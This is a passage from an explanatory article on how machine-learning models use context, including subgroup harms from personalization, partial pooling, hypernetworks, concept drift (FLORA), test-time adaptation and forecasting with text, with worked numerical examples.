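The second version shows the parameters changing. A high reading adds 80 points to the risk at rest, but 56 after exercise. Without the term HE, a model with an exercise column can shift every prediction for people who have exercised, but a high reading must add the same number of points for everyone.

Because of this restriction, adding context can make a model worse for some people, as Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun show in *When Personalization Harms Performance* (2022). They construct a task with 101 people in which age and sex matter only in combination.

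| Group | Correct label | Errors without age and sex | Errors with a column for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 young women | Negative | 0 | 24 |
| 25 young men | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 25 older women | Positive | 25 | 0 |
| 27 older men | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The model has to raise the score for being young in order to classify young men as positive, and for being a woman in order to classify older women as positive. Young women get both increases, so the model misclassifies all of them. Total errors still fall from 50 to 24, so a developer who looked only at the total would keep the columns.

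Suriyakumar and colleagues found a milder version in real data on sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. Adding age group and sex to a logistic regression reduced its overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those increases amount to errors on about three more women and one more man, so the example is little evidence of how common the problem is. Developers can check for it with little effort by training a second model without the context and comparing the two models' errors in each group.

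Some context changes gradually, such as the number of minutes since someone stopped exercising. A varying-coefficient model handles this by making each coefficient a function of the context:

y = Σ_j β_j(c) x_j + ε,

where ε is random error. One way to estimate the coefficients for a context c* is to fit the model to all the cases, but give the most weight to those from similar contexts:

θ̂(c*) = argmax_θ Σ_i K(c_i, c*) ℓ_i(θ).

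Here ℓ_i(θ) measures how well the parameters fit case i, and K measures how similar that case's context is to c*. For someone who stopped exercising 20 minutes ago, the estimate would rely mostly on people who had stopped 15 to 25 minutes before their reading. A narrower window leaves fewer people and makes the estimate noisier, while a wider one begins to include people at rest.

Normalisation turns out to be a special case of the same idea. A linear model of the normalised feature is

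a + b(x − μ(c))/σ(c) = [a − bμ(c)/σ(c)] + [b/σ(c)]x,

so both the starting level and the slope depend on the context. Yet the model has only two parameters to learn from labelled cases, a and b, because μ and σ come from the readings alone. It is therefore cheap, but it is right only if the contexts differ in just this way.

If nobody knows what form θ(c) should take, a developer can train a neural network to produce it. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes these networks, called hypernetworks. A hypernetwork takes in the context and outputs the parameters of a second model, which makes the prediction. The developer trains the hypernetwork by passing the prediction's error back through the second model to adjust the hypernetwork's own parameters. The trained hypernetwork can then produce a model for a new context in a single calculation, without further training.

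A hypernetwork can take context that isn't a column in a table. *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026) lists examples that use a description of the task, the layer of the network to be filled in, or a few labelled cases. *iLTM* (2025) uses an entire dataset and generates a network to make predictions for it. Some other designs need less computation. FiLM, which Yao and colleagues describe, keeps a shared network and uses the context only to scale and shift the features inside it.

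At the extreme, a model can have separate parameters for every case. *Learning to estimate sample-specific transcriptional networks for 7,000 tumors* (Ellington, Lengerich and colleagues, 2025) estimates a separate network of gene activity for each tumour. One tumour cannot supply enough data for this, so nearly all the information about its network has to come from the other tumours.

### Partial pooling

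A model of death rates at many hospitals could use one rate for all of them or estimate each hospital's rate separately. The first option ignores real differences, and the second is unreliable for small hospitals. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

estimate = w × (hospital's own rate) + (1 − w) × (overall rate), with w = n/(n + k).

Here n is the hospital's number of patients, and k is the number of patients at which the hospital's own rate and the overall rate get equal weight. Suppose k is 30, the hospital's own rate is 30% and the overall rate is 20%.

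| Patients at the hospital | Weight on its own rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 22.5% |
| 30 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 300 | 0.91 | 29.1% |

The caution about the smaller hospital makes sense because, even if its true death rate were 20%, it would have three or more deaths among ten patients about a third of the time. A hospital with 300 patients and the same true rate would almost never reach 90 deaths.

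The value of k can also be estimated from the data. It is the variance of outcomes among patients within a hospital, divided by the variance of the true rates between hospitals. At a rate of 20%, the variance among patients is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so a k of 30 means that the hospitals' true rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the hospitals were more alike, k would be larger and the estimates would stay closer to the overall rate.

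Mixed-effects models build this averaging into a regression. They have coefficients that apply everywhere, called fixed effects, and a deviation for each group, called a random effect:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε, with u ~ N(0, G).

X contains the inputs, β the shared coefficients and u the deviations, while Z records which group each case belongs to. The model assumes that the deviations come from a normal distribution centred on zero, so a large estimated deviation requires more evidence. Deviations can apply to slopes as well as overall levels, so a symptom could raise the risk more at one hospital than at another. For yes-or-no outcomes, the model usually works with log-odds and the weights no longer follow n/(n + k) exactly, but the estimates for small groups still move furthest towards the average.

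*An administrative model for benchmarking hospitals on their 30-day sepsis mortality* uses a model of this kind to compare hospitals, and adjusts small hospitals' rates towards the state-wide average. According to *Development and validation of risk-adjusted quality indicators for the long-term outcome*, a study of sepsis care in Germany, earlier research found that such estimates predict a hospital's future performance better than ordinary logistic regression does.

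The average for all hospitals can be the wrong target, though. *Differential Safety Between Top-Ranked Cancer Hospitals and Their Affiliates* warns that this kind of adjustment generally makes hospitals with few patients look better than they are. That would happen if small hospitals had worse results because their staff had less practice. Hospital size is also context, and the first calculation left it out. Suppose small hospitals average 28% in the example above. Pooling the ten-patient hospital with other small hospitals would then give an estimate of 28.5%, compared with 22.5% when it was pooled with all hospitals.

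### Explicit and implicit adaptation

Large neural networks can adapt to context without a separate formula for θ(c). In a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, an operation called attention combines information from other items in the input and gives more weight to the relevant ones. Yao and colleagues call this kind of adaptation implicit. They argue that, under certain conditions, implicit and explicit adaptation are both equivalent to a standard method called kernel ridge regression.

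Kernel ridge regression predicts a new outcome from old outcomes, using a function called a kernel to measure how similar two cases are. The prediction is

ŷ = kᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y,

where y lists the old outcomes, K holds the similarities among the old cases, and k holds their similarities to the new one. I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that keeps the model from fitting noise.

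For explicit adaptation, Yao and colleagues assume that θ(c) = Bφ(c), where φ(c) describes the context in numbers and training sets the matrix B. The prediction then depends on every product of an input and a context feature. In the thermometer example, let x be (1, H) and φ(c) be (1, E). The products are 1, H, E and HE, which are the four terms in the earlier formula. Fitting their coefficients by ridge regression gives the same predictions as kernel ridge regression with the kernel

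(x · x′) × (φ(c) · φ(c′)).

By this measure, two people with high readings have a similarity of 4 if both were measured after exercise, but 2 if one was measured at rest. Cases from the other context still affect the prediction, but they carry less weight.

For implicit adaptation, the proof covers a single layer of linear attention, which is much simpler than the attention in working transformers. If the attention stays fixed and training changes only the final linear step, the layer supplies fixed features, and ridge regression on them is again kernel ridge regression. If training also changes the attention, the result holds only approximately, and only while the parameters stay close to their starting values. Both parts assume squared error and a linear final step. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not cover other losses, such as the one in logistic regression, or nonlinear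 outputs. They also call it "expository" because it combines known facts.

"Equivalent" is also too strong. Both methods have the form of kernel ridge regression, but their kernels can differ, so their predictions can too. In the proof, the attention weights for each case add up to one, so doubling every number in x leaves the implicit model's prediction unchanged, while the explicit model's doubles. The result is still useful as an analogy, since attention and varying coefficients both determine which past cases count most. It does not show that a full-sized language model treats context in its text input this way.

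### When added context makes predictions worse

Each added context variable divides the data further. If 1,000 cases come from ten hospitals, four shifts and five years, each of the 200 combinations has five cases on average. A model that fits each combination separately will mostly learn noise. Partial pooling reduces this problem, and choosing different data may also help. Yao and colleagues describe an analysis of varying-coefficient models which found that, for a fixed number of cases, it can be better to add new contexts than to collect more cases from the old ones. The benefit appeared only once the model had covered enough contexts to generalise to new ones.

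A model can also use context as a proxy for the label. In the X-ray study, recognising the hospital helped the networks to predict pneumonia, because pneumonia was much more common at one of the two training hospitals. A column naming the hospital would have made this shortcut even easier. Yao and colleagues call this failure spurious adaptation. More data of the same kind reduces the effect of noise but does not fix this failure, because further images from the two hospitals would show the same pattern. The remedies are to add data from other environments or to use a training method that makes the model ignore such context.

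The hospital's name can still be a legitimate clue to a patient's risk if the model will run only at those two hospitals and their pneumonia rates are stable. A column that staff fill in after the diagnosis can't help predict pneumonia in new patients. For example, the ward might predict pneumonia very well in old data because doctors had already sent the pneumonia patients there, but a new patient would not yet have a ward.

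A third difficulty is handling a context that never occurred in training. A column for each known hospital carries no information about a new one, and if the new hospital gets a zero in every column, the model may treat it as the hospital that the developer coded as all zeros. For a new hospital, partial pooling starts from the overall rate, and normalisation can start from the hospital's unlabelled readings. Describing hospitals by properties such as size and share of cancer patients lets a model use data from similar ones, if the training data include any.

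This difficulty probably explains a negative result from Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*. They studied experiments with CRISPR-Cas13d, a tool that targets RNA molecules in cells. They had no direct measurements of how well it worked, so they used weak supervision, which means training on an indirect label. For each of about 252,000 types of RNA molecule, the label came from the difference between day 7 and day 2 in one human cell line. They trained models to predict this label from the molecule's abundance in a given sample.

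The researchers then added columns that identified the context. In the table, an R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Trained on → tested on | R² without context columns | R² with context columns |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 → day 2, same cell line | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| Day 2 → day 2, different cell line | 0.331 | 0.331 |
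| Day 2 → day 7, same cell line | −0.145 | −0.145 |

Shoeibi and colleagues conclude that the models fail across time because the relation between the inputs and the label is unstable, not because they lack context. But the identical figures suggest a simpler reason why the columns had no effect. The paper describes training each model in a single context. If that was done here too, the column for day 2 had the same value in every training case, so the model could not have learned anything from it.

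The failure across time is also hard to interpret. The label is based on day 7 minus day 2, so by arithmetic alone, a molecule that is abundant on day 2 tends to have a lower label and one that is abundant on day 7 a higher one. The relation between abundance and label would therefore change between the two days even if the biology did not. The measurement method also seems to have changed, since the paper's references describe the day 2 data as mRNA sequencing and the day 7 data as total RNA sequencing.

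When Shoeibi and colleagues recalculated the labels using separate molecules, the linear model's R² within day 2 fell to 0.051. It was 0.006 across time and −0.227 across cell lines, so a change in time was no longer harder for the model than a change in cell line. They nevertheless say the overall pattern stayed the same.

To find out whether the context columns can help, someone would have to train a model on molecules from both days and test it on other molecules from the same two days. Even if the columns helped, columns for days 2 and 7 would give the model no information about day 14. To handle day 14, the model would need the day as a number and enough different days in the training data to learn how the relation changes over time.

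## Inferring context that was not recorded

Even if nobody recorded the context, the data may contain traces of it. Cases close together in time often share a context, because a heatwave or a faulty sensor affects many readings in a row. Cases with similar inputs often share one too. Turney suggests using both patterns to infer the missing context. A developer can add each case's date or position in the file as an input, or use a clustering algorithm to group cases with similar inputs and add each case's group as an input.

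Suppose the thermometer records omit exercise but include pulse. Clustering might separate fast pulses from slow ones, and the developer could then use the groups in place of the missing exercise data. But illness also raises the pulse, so the fast group would include some sick people who had been resting. Turney warns that clusters may predict the outcome directly, and that this may explain some of the success of methods that combine clustering with classification. A cluster that predicts illness is harmless as an extra input, but if the developer uses it to normalise temperatures, the rescaling would remove some of the evidence of illness.

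### Following a stream of cases

*Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts* (Widmer and Kubat, 1996) describes FLORA, a family of algorithms that use time order. Cases arrive one at a time, and the algorithm predicts each outcome before receiving the correct answer. Kubat had applied an early version to a group of computers that shared work. It had to recognise overloaded machines from the lengths of their queues, but the meaning of a long queue depended on the type of work, which was hidden.

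FLORA keeps a window of recent cases and a set of simple rules that fit them. It makes predictions with rules that match only positive cases in the window. Rules that match both positive and negative cases go into a reserve.

In the main test, the cases were objects with a size, a colour and a shape. For the first 40 cases, an object was positive if it was small and red. For the next 40 it was positive if it was green or circular, and for the last 40 if it was medium or large. Suppose a small red square arrives just after the first change. The rule "small and red" wrongly predicts a positive, so FLORA moves that rule into the reserve. FLORA can't replace it with the new rule "green" until it forgets the green objects still in the window that were negative under the old definition.

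After each new case, FLORA adjusts how much it forgets based on its recent accuracy and how compact its rules are. Compactness is measured by the number of positive cases covered per condition. For example, the rule "small and red" has two conditions, so if it covers ten positive cases, it covers five per condition. A low figure means FLORA is using many detailed rules to fit a few cases, which tends to happen when the window of recent cases mixes two contexts.

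| State of the rules | Cases forgotten | Effect on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1.2 positive cases per condition, or accuracy below 70% and falling | Oldest 20% | Shrinks quickly |
| More than 8 per condition and accuracy above 70% | 2 | Shrinks by one |
| More than 4 per condition and accuracy above 70% | 1 | Stays the same |
| Anything else | 0 | Grows by one |

A later version, FLORA3, also stores its rules when they are stable, in case an old context returns. When the first row of the table applies, it takes these steps:

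1. It looks for stored sets of rules that agree with the latest case, and picks the one with the best ratio of positive to negative matches in the window.
2. It updates that set using the cases in the window and deletes rules that match none of them.
3. It adopts the updated set if it is more concise than the current one.

Widmer and Kubat tested this by cycling through the three definitions three times. Once definitions began to recur, FLORA3 recovered faster than the version without storage in almost every period. But it did worse when the third definition first appeared, which they attribute to the algorithm wrongly restoring an old set of rules. It also usually stored four to seven contexts, although there were only three.

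These were artificial tasks with a few attributes, and Widmer and Kubat set the thresholds by hand. Some streams are also impossible to predict. If the correct answer switched at random between "always positive" and "always negative" after every case, past cases would contain no information about the next answer.

FLORA also needs the correct answer soon after each prediction. The neural network method in *Implicit Context-aware Learning and Discovery for Streaming Data Analytics* (Lore and Reddy, 2019) has the same limitation. For each context, it trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. If the classifier's accuracy over about 20 cases falls below 90%, the algorithm checks whether any stored autoencoder can reconstruct the new case well. If none can, it starts a new context and gives the classifier the context's number as an input. The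 autoencoders' input includes the label, so when labels are missing, Lore and Reddy suggest filling the gap with a placeholder and averaging over several cases, or asking an expert to identify the context.

### Adapting to a batch of unlabelled cases

A hospital that has just installed a model may have thousands of patients' inputs and no outcomes yet. The inputs can still help if the developer trained the model to use them. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, study models that receive each case x together with a batch S of other inputs from the same environment:

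ŷ = f(x, h(S)).

Here the network h summarises the batch, ignoring its order, and the network f makes the prediction. The developer trains both on data from many environments, so h learns to keep the information that helps f predict.

In the thermometer example, 50% of readings are high among people at rest and 90% among people who have just exercised. If a batch from the sports centre has 74% high readings, 60% of the people there must have exercised. A model trained at sites with different shares of exercisers could learn this relation and lower its prediction for a high reading from 84% to the correct 65%, without any diagnoses from the centre. That removes the 0.028 of squared error that came from using the first clinic's mix, but not the 0.018 that comes from not knowing which individuals exercised.

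The batch also has to be large enough. Sampling error would typically put the estimated share of exercisers off by about 22 percentage points with 25 readings and about 11 with 100.

Müller and colleagues prove that a batch can help only under two conditions. The environment must affect the outcome for a given input, which rules out pure covariate shift. The batch must also reveal something about the environment that the case itself doesn't. For example, if the edge of a brain scan already shows which company made the scanner, other scans add nothing about the manufacturer.

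Meeting both conditions is enough if the batch identifies the environment exactly, but may not be enough otherwise. For example, a batch of scans might show which scanner was used, while the outcomes depend on how the local doctors label the scans. Developers can check for a benefit on data where they know the environment, by comparing models trained with and without the batch, and with and without the environment's name. This check can mislead if the model fits poorly. If the true relation is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, knowing the environment may seem to help even when it adds no information.

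### Giving earlier cases to a sequence model

A summary of a batch may lose a detail that matters for one case. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) instead give a transformer all the earlier inputs and let its attention pick out the relevant ones. Each round of training draws a sequence of cases from one randomly chosen environment, and the model predicts each case's label from its input and the inputs before it. The context excludes earlier labels, so in use the model needs only the new environment's inputs as they arrive. Yao and colleagues show that, under narrow conditions, this implicit kind of adaptation is equivalent to the explicit kind.

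Gupta and colleagues tested the method on images from environments that were not in the training data. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters, and each writer is an environment. Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by different angles, Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and Tiny ImageNet-C contains photographs with different kinds of damage. The last column of the table is for a version of the method whose training sequences mixed images from all the environments.

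| Average accuracy | Ordinary training | New method, no earlier cases | 25 earlier cases | 100 earlier cases | 100 earlier cases, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 80.9% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 92.7% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.3% |

The FEMNIST result is good evidence that a model can infer context from unlabelled cases. Accuracy rose by 8.5 points with 25 earlier characters from the same writer, and most of the gain disappeared when the training sequences mixed writers. It makes sense that earlier characters help, because someone who crosses their sevens probably means a 1 when they draw a plain stroke. Accuracy for the worst-served writer also rose, from 59.8% with no earlier characters to 69.3% with 25.

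The results were different on the two largest datasets in the table. On Camelyon17, the method beat ordinary training by 23 points before it had received any earlier cases, and receiving them lowered its accuracy slightly. On Tiny ImageNet-C, earlier cases accounted for only 0.9 of the 7.4 points gained. Mixing the environments in training made almost no difference on either dataset. These gains therefore did not come from the model inferring which hospital or which kind of damage it faced.

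Gupta and colleagues suggest that the network learned to extract better features from each image from being trained on sequences. They also trained the same transformer without context, and it scored 50.1% on Camelyon17. That rules out the transformer alone as the explanation, but 50.1% is about chance on a yes-or-no task, so the training may have failed.

Adapting to unlabelled data can also severely reduce accuracy. Gupta and colleagues compared their method with TENT, which adjusts a model's parameters to make its predictions on the new data more confident. With 100 cases, TENT raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 67.9% to 89.4%. With 25 cases from Tiny ImageNet-C, it cut accuracy from 31.7% to 1.6%. More confident predictions are not necessarily more accurate, and without labels TENT could not detect the drop. *Test-Time Visual In-Context Tuning* (2025) retrains a vision model on each test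 image, but it likewise cannot guarantee a useful training signal for every kind of new data.

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) develops the same idea theoretically. It treats the inputs in a prompt as a sample from an environment, and a transformer with fixed parameters converts this sample into a rule for making predictions. This can work only if environments that need different rules also produce different inputs.

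### When no amount of unlabelled data can help

One of Lore and Reddy's tests does not meet this requirement. They used sensor data from a ship's engine and labelled each compressor as healthy or unhealthy according to its wear. The cut-off switched between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but the sensor data came from the same source throughout.

Suppose two fleets run identical ships, but fleet A replaces compressors early and fleet B replaces them late. A model has to predict which compressors a fleet's engineers will call unhealthy.

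| Compressor's wear | Share of compressors | Fleet A's label | Fleet B's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth | 10% | Healthy | Healthy |
| In between | 80% | Unhealthy | Healthy |
| Highest tenth | 10% | Unhealthy | Unhealthy |

A developer receives a batch of sensor readings from one fleet and wants to know which. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | batch) = P(batch | A) P(A) / [P(batch | A) P(A) + P(batch | B) P(B)].

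Because the fleets produce the same readings, P(batch | A) equals P(batch | B). These terms cancel in Bayes' rule, leaving P(A | batch) = P(A). If the fleets were equally likely at the start, they are still equally likely after a million readings, and the best prediction for a compressor in the middle group remains 50%.

A single label from the middle group would settle the question. A randomly chosen compressor has an 80% chance of being in that group, and a random sample of three has a 99% chance of including at least one from it. A written note of which fleet owns the ship would settle it without any labels. The next section covers models that can read such notes.

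A warning system based on the inputs would not help either. Müller and colleagues flag a new environment when the summary of its batch is far from those in the training data, so that the developer can switch to a more cautious model. If the training data came only from fleet A, this method would not flag a batch from fleet B, because the two fleets' summaries would be too similar.

In their guarantee for new environments, Gupta and colleagues assume that each class, such as sick or healthy, produces inputs with its own normal distribution. Unlabelled data can reveal two clusters but not which one is the sick class. They therefore restrict the guarantee to environments that are closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its two classes swapped.

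A few labels can replace that assumption. *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers* (2026) studies transformers that receive some labelled cases and many unlabelled ones, and predict all the missing labels together. The labelled cases can show which label belongs to each cluster, while the unlabelled cases help locate the clusters more precisely.

### Learning the context by acting

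A robot can learn about its context by acting and measuring what happens. *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2013) gives the standard way to describe such problems. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the current state s and the action a determine the probabilities of the next state s′ and the reward. In the hidden-parameter version, they also depend on something the decision-maker cannot observe, z:

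s′ ~ P(s′ | s, a, z).

For a robot, z could be the weight of its load or the friction of the floor. If z were known and constant, the problem would be an ordinary decision process. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) defines a two-agent version of the problem in which z can also change during the task.

Suppose a delivery cart weighs 20 kg when empty, and its controller doesn't know the load or the floor. The force on the cart equals its mass times its acceleration, plus the resistance of the floor. One control step could go like this:

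1. The controller looks up its recent history. A push of 60 newtons gave an acceleration of 1 m/s², and a push of 90 newtons gave 2 m/s².
2. It estimates the context. An extra 30 newtons added 1 m/s², so the mass is 30 kg and the load is 10 kg. Of the first push, 30 newtons went into acceleration, so the other 30 went into overcoming the floor's resistance.
3. It chooses an action. To accelerate at 1.5 m/s², it applies 30 × 1.5 + 30 = 75 newtons.

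A controller that assumed an empty cart and 20 newtons of resistance would have applied 50 newtons, and the cart would have accelerated at only 0.67 m/s². After the push, the controller adds the new measurement to its history and repeats the calculation.

If both earlier pushes had been 60 newtons, the history would also have fitted an empty cart on a rougher floor with 40 newtons of resistance. As with the two fleets, more data of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations. But the controller could distinguish them by pushing harder, because at 90 newtons the loaded cart would accelerate at 2 m/s² and the empty one at 2.5 m/s².

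Walking robots have too many moving parts for such a simple formula, so developers train a network to estimate the conditions. In Rapid Motor Adaptation (2021), Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a walking controller in a simulator that supplied the true friction and load. Those values aren't available on a real robot, so they then trained a second network to estimate a summary of them from the robot's recent states and actions.

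How well this works in unfamiliar conditions depends on what the network has learned to do. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study world models, which predict what will happen in an environment. They distinguish recognising an environment from learning a new one. A cart's network trained only with loads of 0 and 10 kg might recognise those two and treat a 5 kg load as one of them. Wang and colleagues find that long histories and diverse training environments matter most for developing these abilities.

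### Noise, delay and faults that become normal

Every method that infers context from recent data needs a threshold for how much evidence of a change is enough. For example, if a model is wrong 10% of the time in a stable context and 50% after a change, an alarm could sound when at least 30% of recent predictions are wrong.

| Predictions checked | Chance of an alarm at any given moment with no change | Typical delay after a change |
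|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 7% | 5 cases |
| Last 40 | 0.04% | 20 cases |

Noise could make FLORA3 grow and shrink its window in the middle of a stable period. This happened when Widmer and Kubat gave random labels to 20% of the training cases, which made about 10% of the labels wrong. Its successor, FLORA4, keeps a rule until the rule's success rate is no longer clearly better than the overall rate of positive cases. FLORA4 reacted more slowly after each change but then overtook FLORA3, especially when the data were noisy. The early delay can still matter if each wrong prediction has serious consequences.

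A system can also detect a real change promptly but respond wrongly, for example by treating a fault as context. If one of the cart's wheels jams and resistance rises from 30 to 90 newtons, the controller will estimate the resistance correctly but attribute it to a rougher floor, and push with 135 newtons instead of 75. Widmer and Kubat's example of gradual change is a measuring device that begins to fail. An algorithm that adapts to the device will keep predicting its output accurately, which may hide the need for repair.

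Anomaly detection, which looks for unusual cases such as faults or medical emergencies, is particularly prone to this error. In *Out of Context*, Wilkinghoff, Madan and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector should test whether an observation is unlikely in its context, P(x | c), rather than unlikely overall, P(x). Their example is a fast heart rate, which is normal during exercise but may be an emergency at rest.

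Suppose someone exercises 10% of the time, and their heart rate exceeds 140 in half of their readings during exercise but in only one in 1,000 at rest. About 5% of all readings then exceed 140, so a detector that flags events rarer than 1% will ignore such a reading even when the person is sitting still. Inferring the context from heart rate alone doesn't help, because 98% of readings above 140 occur during exercise, and the detector will therefore classify almost any emergency as exercise. Wilkinghoff and colleagues warn that choosing the context that best fits an observation hides anomalies, while choosing the one that fits worst exaggerates them.

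Wilkinghoff and colleagues recommend inferring the context of a heart rate reading from a different signal, such as a movement sensor, and judging the reading against that context. This helps only if the problem doesn't affect both signals. A seizure, for example, may cause both a fast heart rate and violent movement, which the sensor could register as exercise. Wilkinghoff and colleagues accept that the context can itself be anomalous, and leave open how a detector should handle that.

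*Out of Context* is a position paper and reports no experiments. One of its arguments also seems too strong. It claims that larger models will not solve the problem if they learn only the overall distribution of the data. But if the data include both movement and heart rate, a model that has learned their joint distribution already contains the conditional one, because

P(heart rate | movement) = P(heart rate, movement) / P(movement).

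In that case the developer needs a different score rather than a different model. The argument is much stronger when there is no signal of the context.

Slow faults are the hardest to separate from a changing context. Suppose a machine's vibration grows by 1% a day, and a detector raises an alarm if today's level is at least 20% above the average of the previous week. Today's level will always be about 4% above that average, so the alarm will never sound, even though the vibration will reach 2.7 times its original level after 100 days. Comparing each reading with the machine's first week would catch the fault after 19 days, but it would also raise false alarms for machines that normally vibrate more as they age, unless the engineers have recorded how much wear to expect.

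## Giving context to a model in words

A written note can give a model context that sensor data cannot provide, such as which fleet owns a ship. It can also supply facts that have no column in the training data. Suppose a bank forecasts daily withdrawals from a cash machine, and builders will close the branch next Tuesday and Wednesday. A column for closures would help only if someone had created it before training and the data included enough past closures for a model to learn their effect. A language model has already learned from other text that nobody can withdraw money from a closed machine, so one sentence about the closure may be enough.

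Write X_H for the past values of a series, X_F for its future values and C for the text. Ordinary forecasting estimates

P(X_F | X_H),

while forecasting with text estimates

P(X_F | X_H, C).

If the machine is out of service one day in 200, a forecast from history alone should give a 0.5% chance of a closure on any given day. The builders' notice should raise that chance to nearly 100% for Tuesday and Wednesday. As in the thermometer example, the forecast without context averages over different situations.

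Text can also explain changes in past data. If a health agency switches from daily to weekly reports, its case counts fall to zero on most days and jump once a week. The numbers alone don't show whether the disease or the reporting has changed, but the agency's announcement does.

An ideal forecaster would never do worse on average with true text than without it, because it could ignore useless text. Language models may do worse with the text, so researchers compare their forecasts with and without it.

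### History alone against history plus text

In *Context is Key*, Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025) wrote 71 forecasting tasks by hand so that the numbers alone would not be enough for a good forecast. Most use real data on subjects such as solar power, unemployment, traffic and cash withdrawals.

Their scoring rule starts from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a whole forecast distribution with the value x that occurred:

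CRPS(F, x) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ x])² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than z, and the bracket equals 1 when z is at least x and 0 otherwise. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error. The benchmark's score gives extra weight to the period that the text affects:

score = α × [½ × average CRPS in that period + ½ × average CRPS elsewhere + 10 × penalty for breaking a stated limit],

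where α puts different tasks on the same scale. Suppose a ten-day forecast is wrong by 100 withdrawals on each of the two days when the machine is closed, and by 10 on each of the others. The ordinary average error is 28, but this rule gives 55 before scaling. If the text matters for the whole forecast, every day counts equally.

The table compares a numerical model, Chronos-Large, with Meta's language model Llama-3.1-405B, which received the text. Lower scores are better, and a task can include more than one kind of context.

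| Kind of context | Example | Chronos-Large, numbers only | Llama-3.1-405B, with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanging facts | The series is solar power, so it is zero at night | 0.314 | 0.174 |
| The past | Sensor maintenance caused the odd readings | 0.179 | 0.146 |
| The future | The cash machine will be closed | 0.379 | 0.075 |
| Related variables | The number of field fires over the same period | 0.255 | 0.164 |
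| Cause and effect | Whether field fires affect the series | 0.460 | 0.398 |
| All tasks | | 0.326 | 0.159 |

Information about the future made the largest difference, and information about cause and effect the smallest.

Llama's error fell by 67.1% when it received the text, which implies a score of about 0.48 without it. That is worse than Chronos-Large, so someone who already had a good numerical model would have reduced their error by only about half by switching to Llama with the text.

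For some tasks, Williams and colleagues also edited the data to match the text. In the cash machine task, they set withdrawals to zero during the closure. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can apply reliable information, not whether it can judge which announcements will come true.

A few very large errors can outweigh many good forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a slightly better average rank than Llama across the tasks, but its average score was much worse, at 0.274. In one task, it failed badly on text that contained scientific notation. When a forecast missed by more than five times the range of the true values, the researchers capped its score at 5. If all 71 tasks had equal weight, a single score of 5 would add 0.07 to the average, nearly half of Llama's average.

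Those language models date from 2024. *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) later ran the same tasks on newer models, which have also been superseded. The newer models' scores are not quite on the original scale, so scores can be safely compared only within the table.

| Model | Numbers only | With text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.509 | 0.114 |
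| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.457 | 0.108 |
| Lag-Llama, a numerical model | 0.382 | – |

Without the text, all three language models did worse than Lag-Llama, so their advantage came from using the text and not from being better at extrapolating numbers.

Ashok and colleagues also asked each model to explain the effect of the text before making its forecast. They counted a task as a success if the explanation was correct and the text at least halved the error in the affected period. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, succeeding in 75% of tasks. In some failures, the explanation was correct but the error didn't fall enough, which the researchers call the "Execution Gap". For example, a model might write that demand will double and then forecast only a slight rise. The gap remained when they varied the required error reduction from 30% to 80%.

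One remedy is to have a numerical model forecast first and the language model correct the result. Correcting Chronos-Large's median forecast improved GPT-5.2's score from 0.271 to 0.167 (lower is better). Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better correcting a forecast than making the whole forecast itself.

### Testing with real events

Handwritten text is cleaner than what a working forecaster would have. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *World2TS*, instead collected real events and linked them to 4,179 series in 31 datasets. The process has five steps:

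1. A language model agent works out what each series measures and proposes a search plan, which people review.
2. The agent searches the web one period at a time. It uses what it finds to write further queries until the coverage is good enough or the search budget runs out.
3. It merges reports of the same event into one record, with a date and the places or organisations involved.
4. It writes a rule for which series the event concerns. For example, a transport strike might apply only to passenger counts in the same city. Software applies the rule and checks that the dates overlap.
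5. People review the events and links before publication.

This produced 1,159 events, including 460 holidays and other calendar dates. The others include storms, policy changes, company results and changes in reporting.

In the forecasting test, the researchers used one series from each of six fields. They tested GPT-5.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and CastFSR-Zero, an agent that chooses a numerical model and adjusts its forecast. None of the systems could search the web. Each received 96 past values, either alone or with context, and had to predict the next 6 or 24. The events in the context had all happened before the forecast began, so they mainly explained the past.

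Context reduced the error in 49 of 54 comparisons, which covered three systems, six fields and three measures of error. The error fell in all 18 comparisons for GPT-5.6, in 16 of 18 for DeepSeek and in 15 of 18 for CastFSR-Zero. The table gives the average absolute error on rescaled data.

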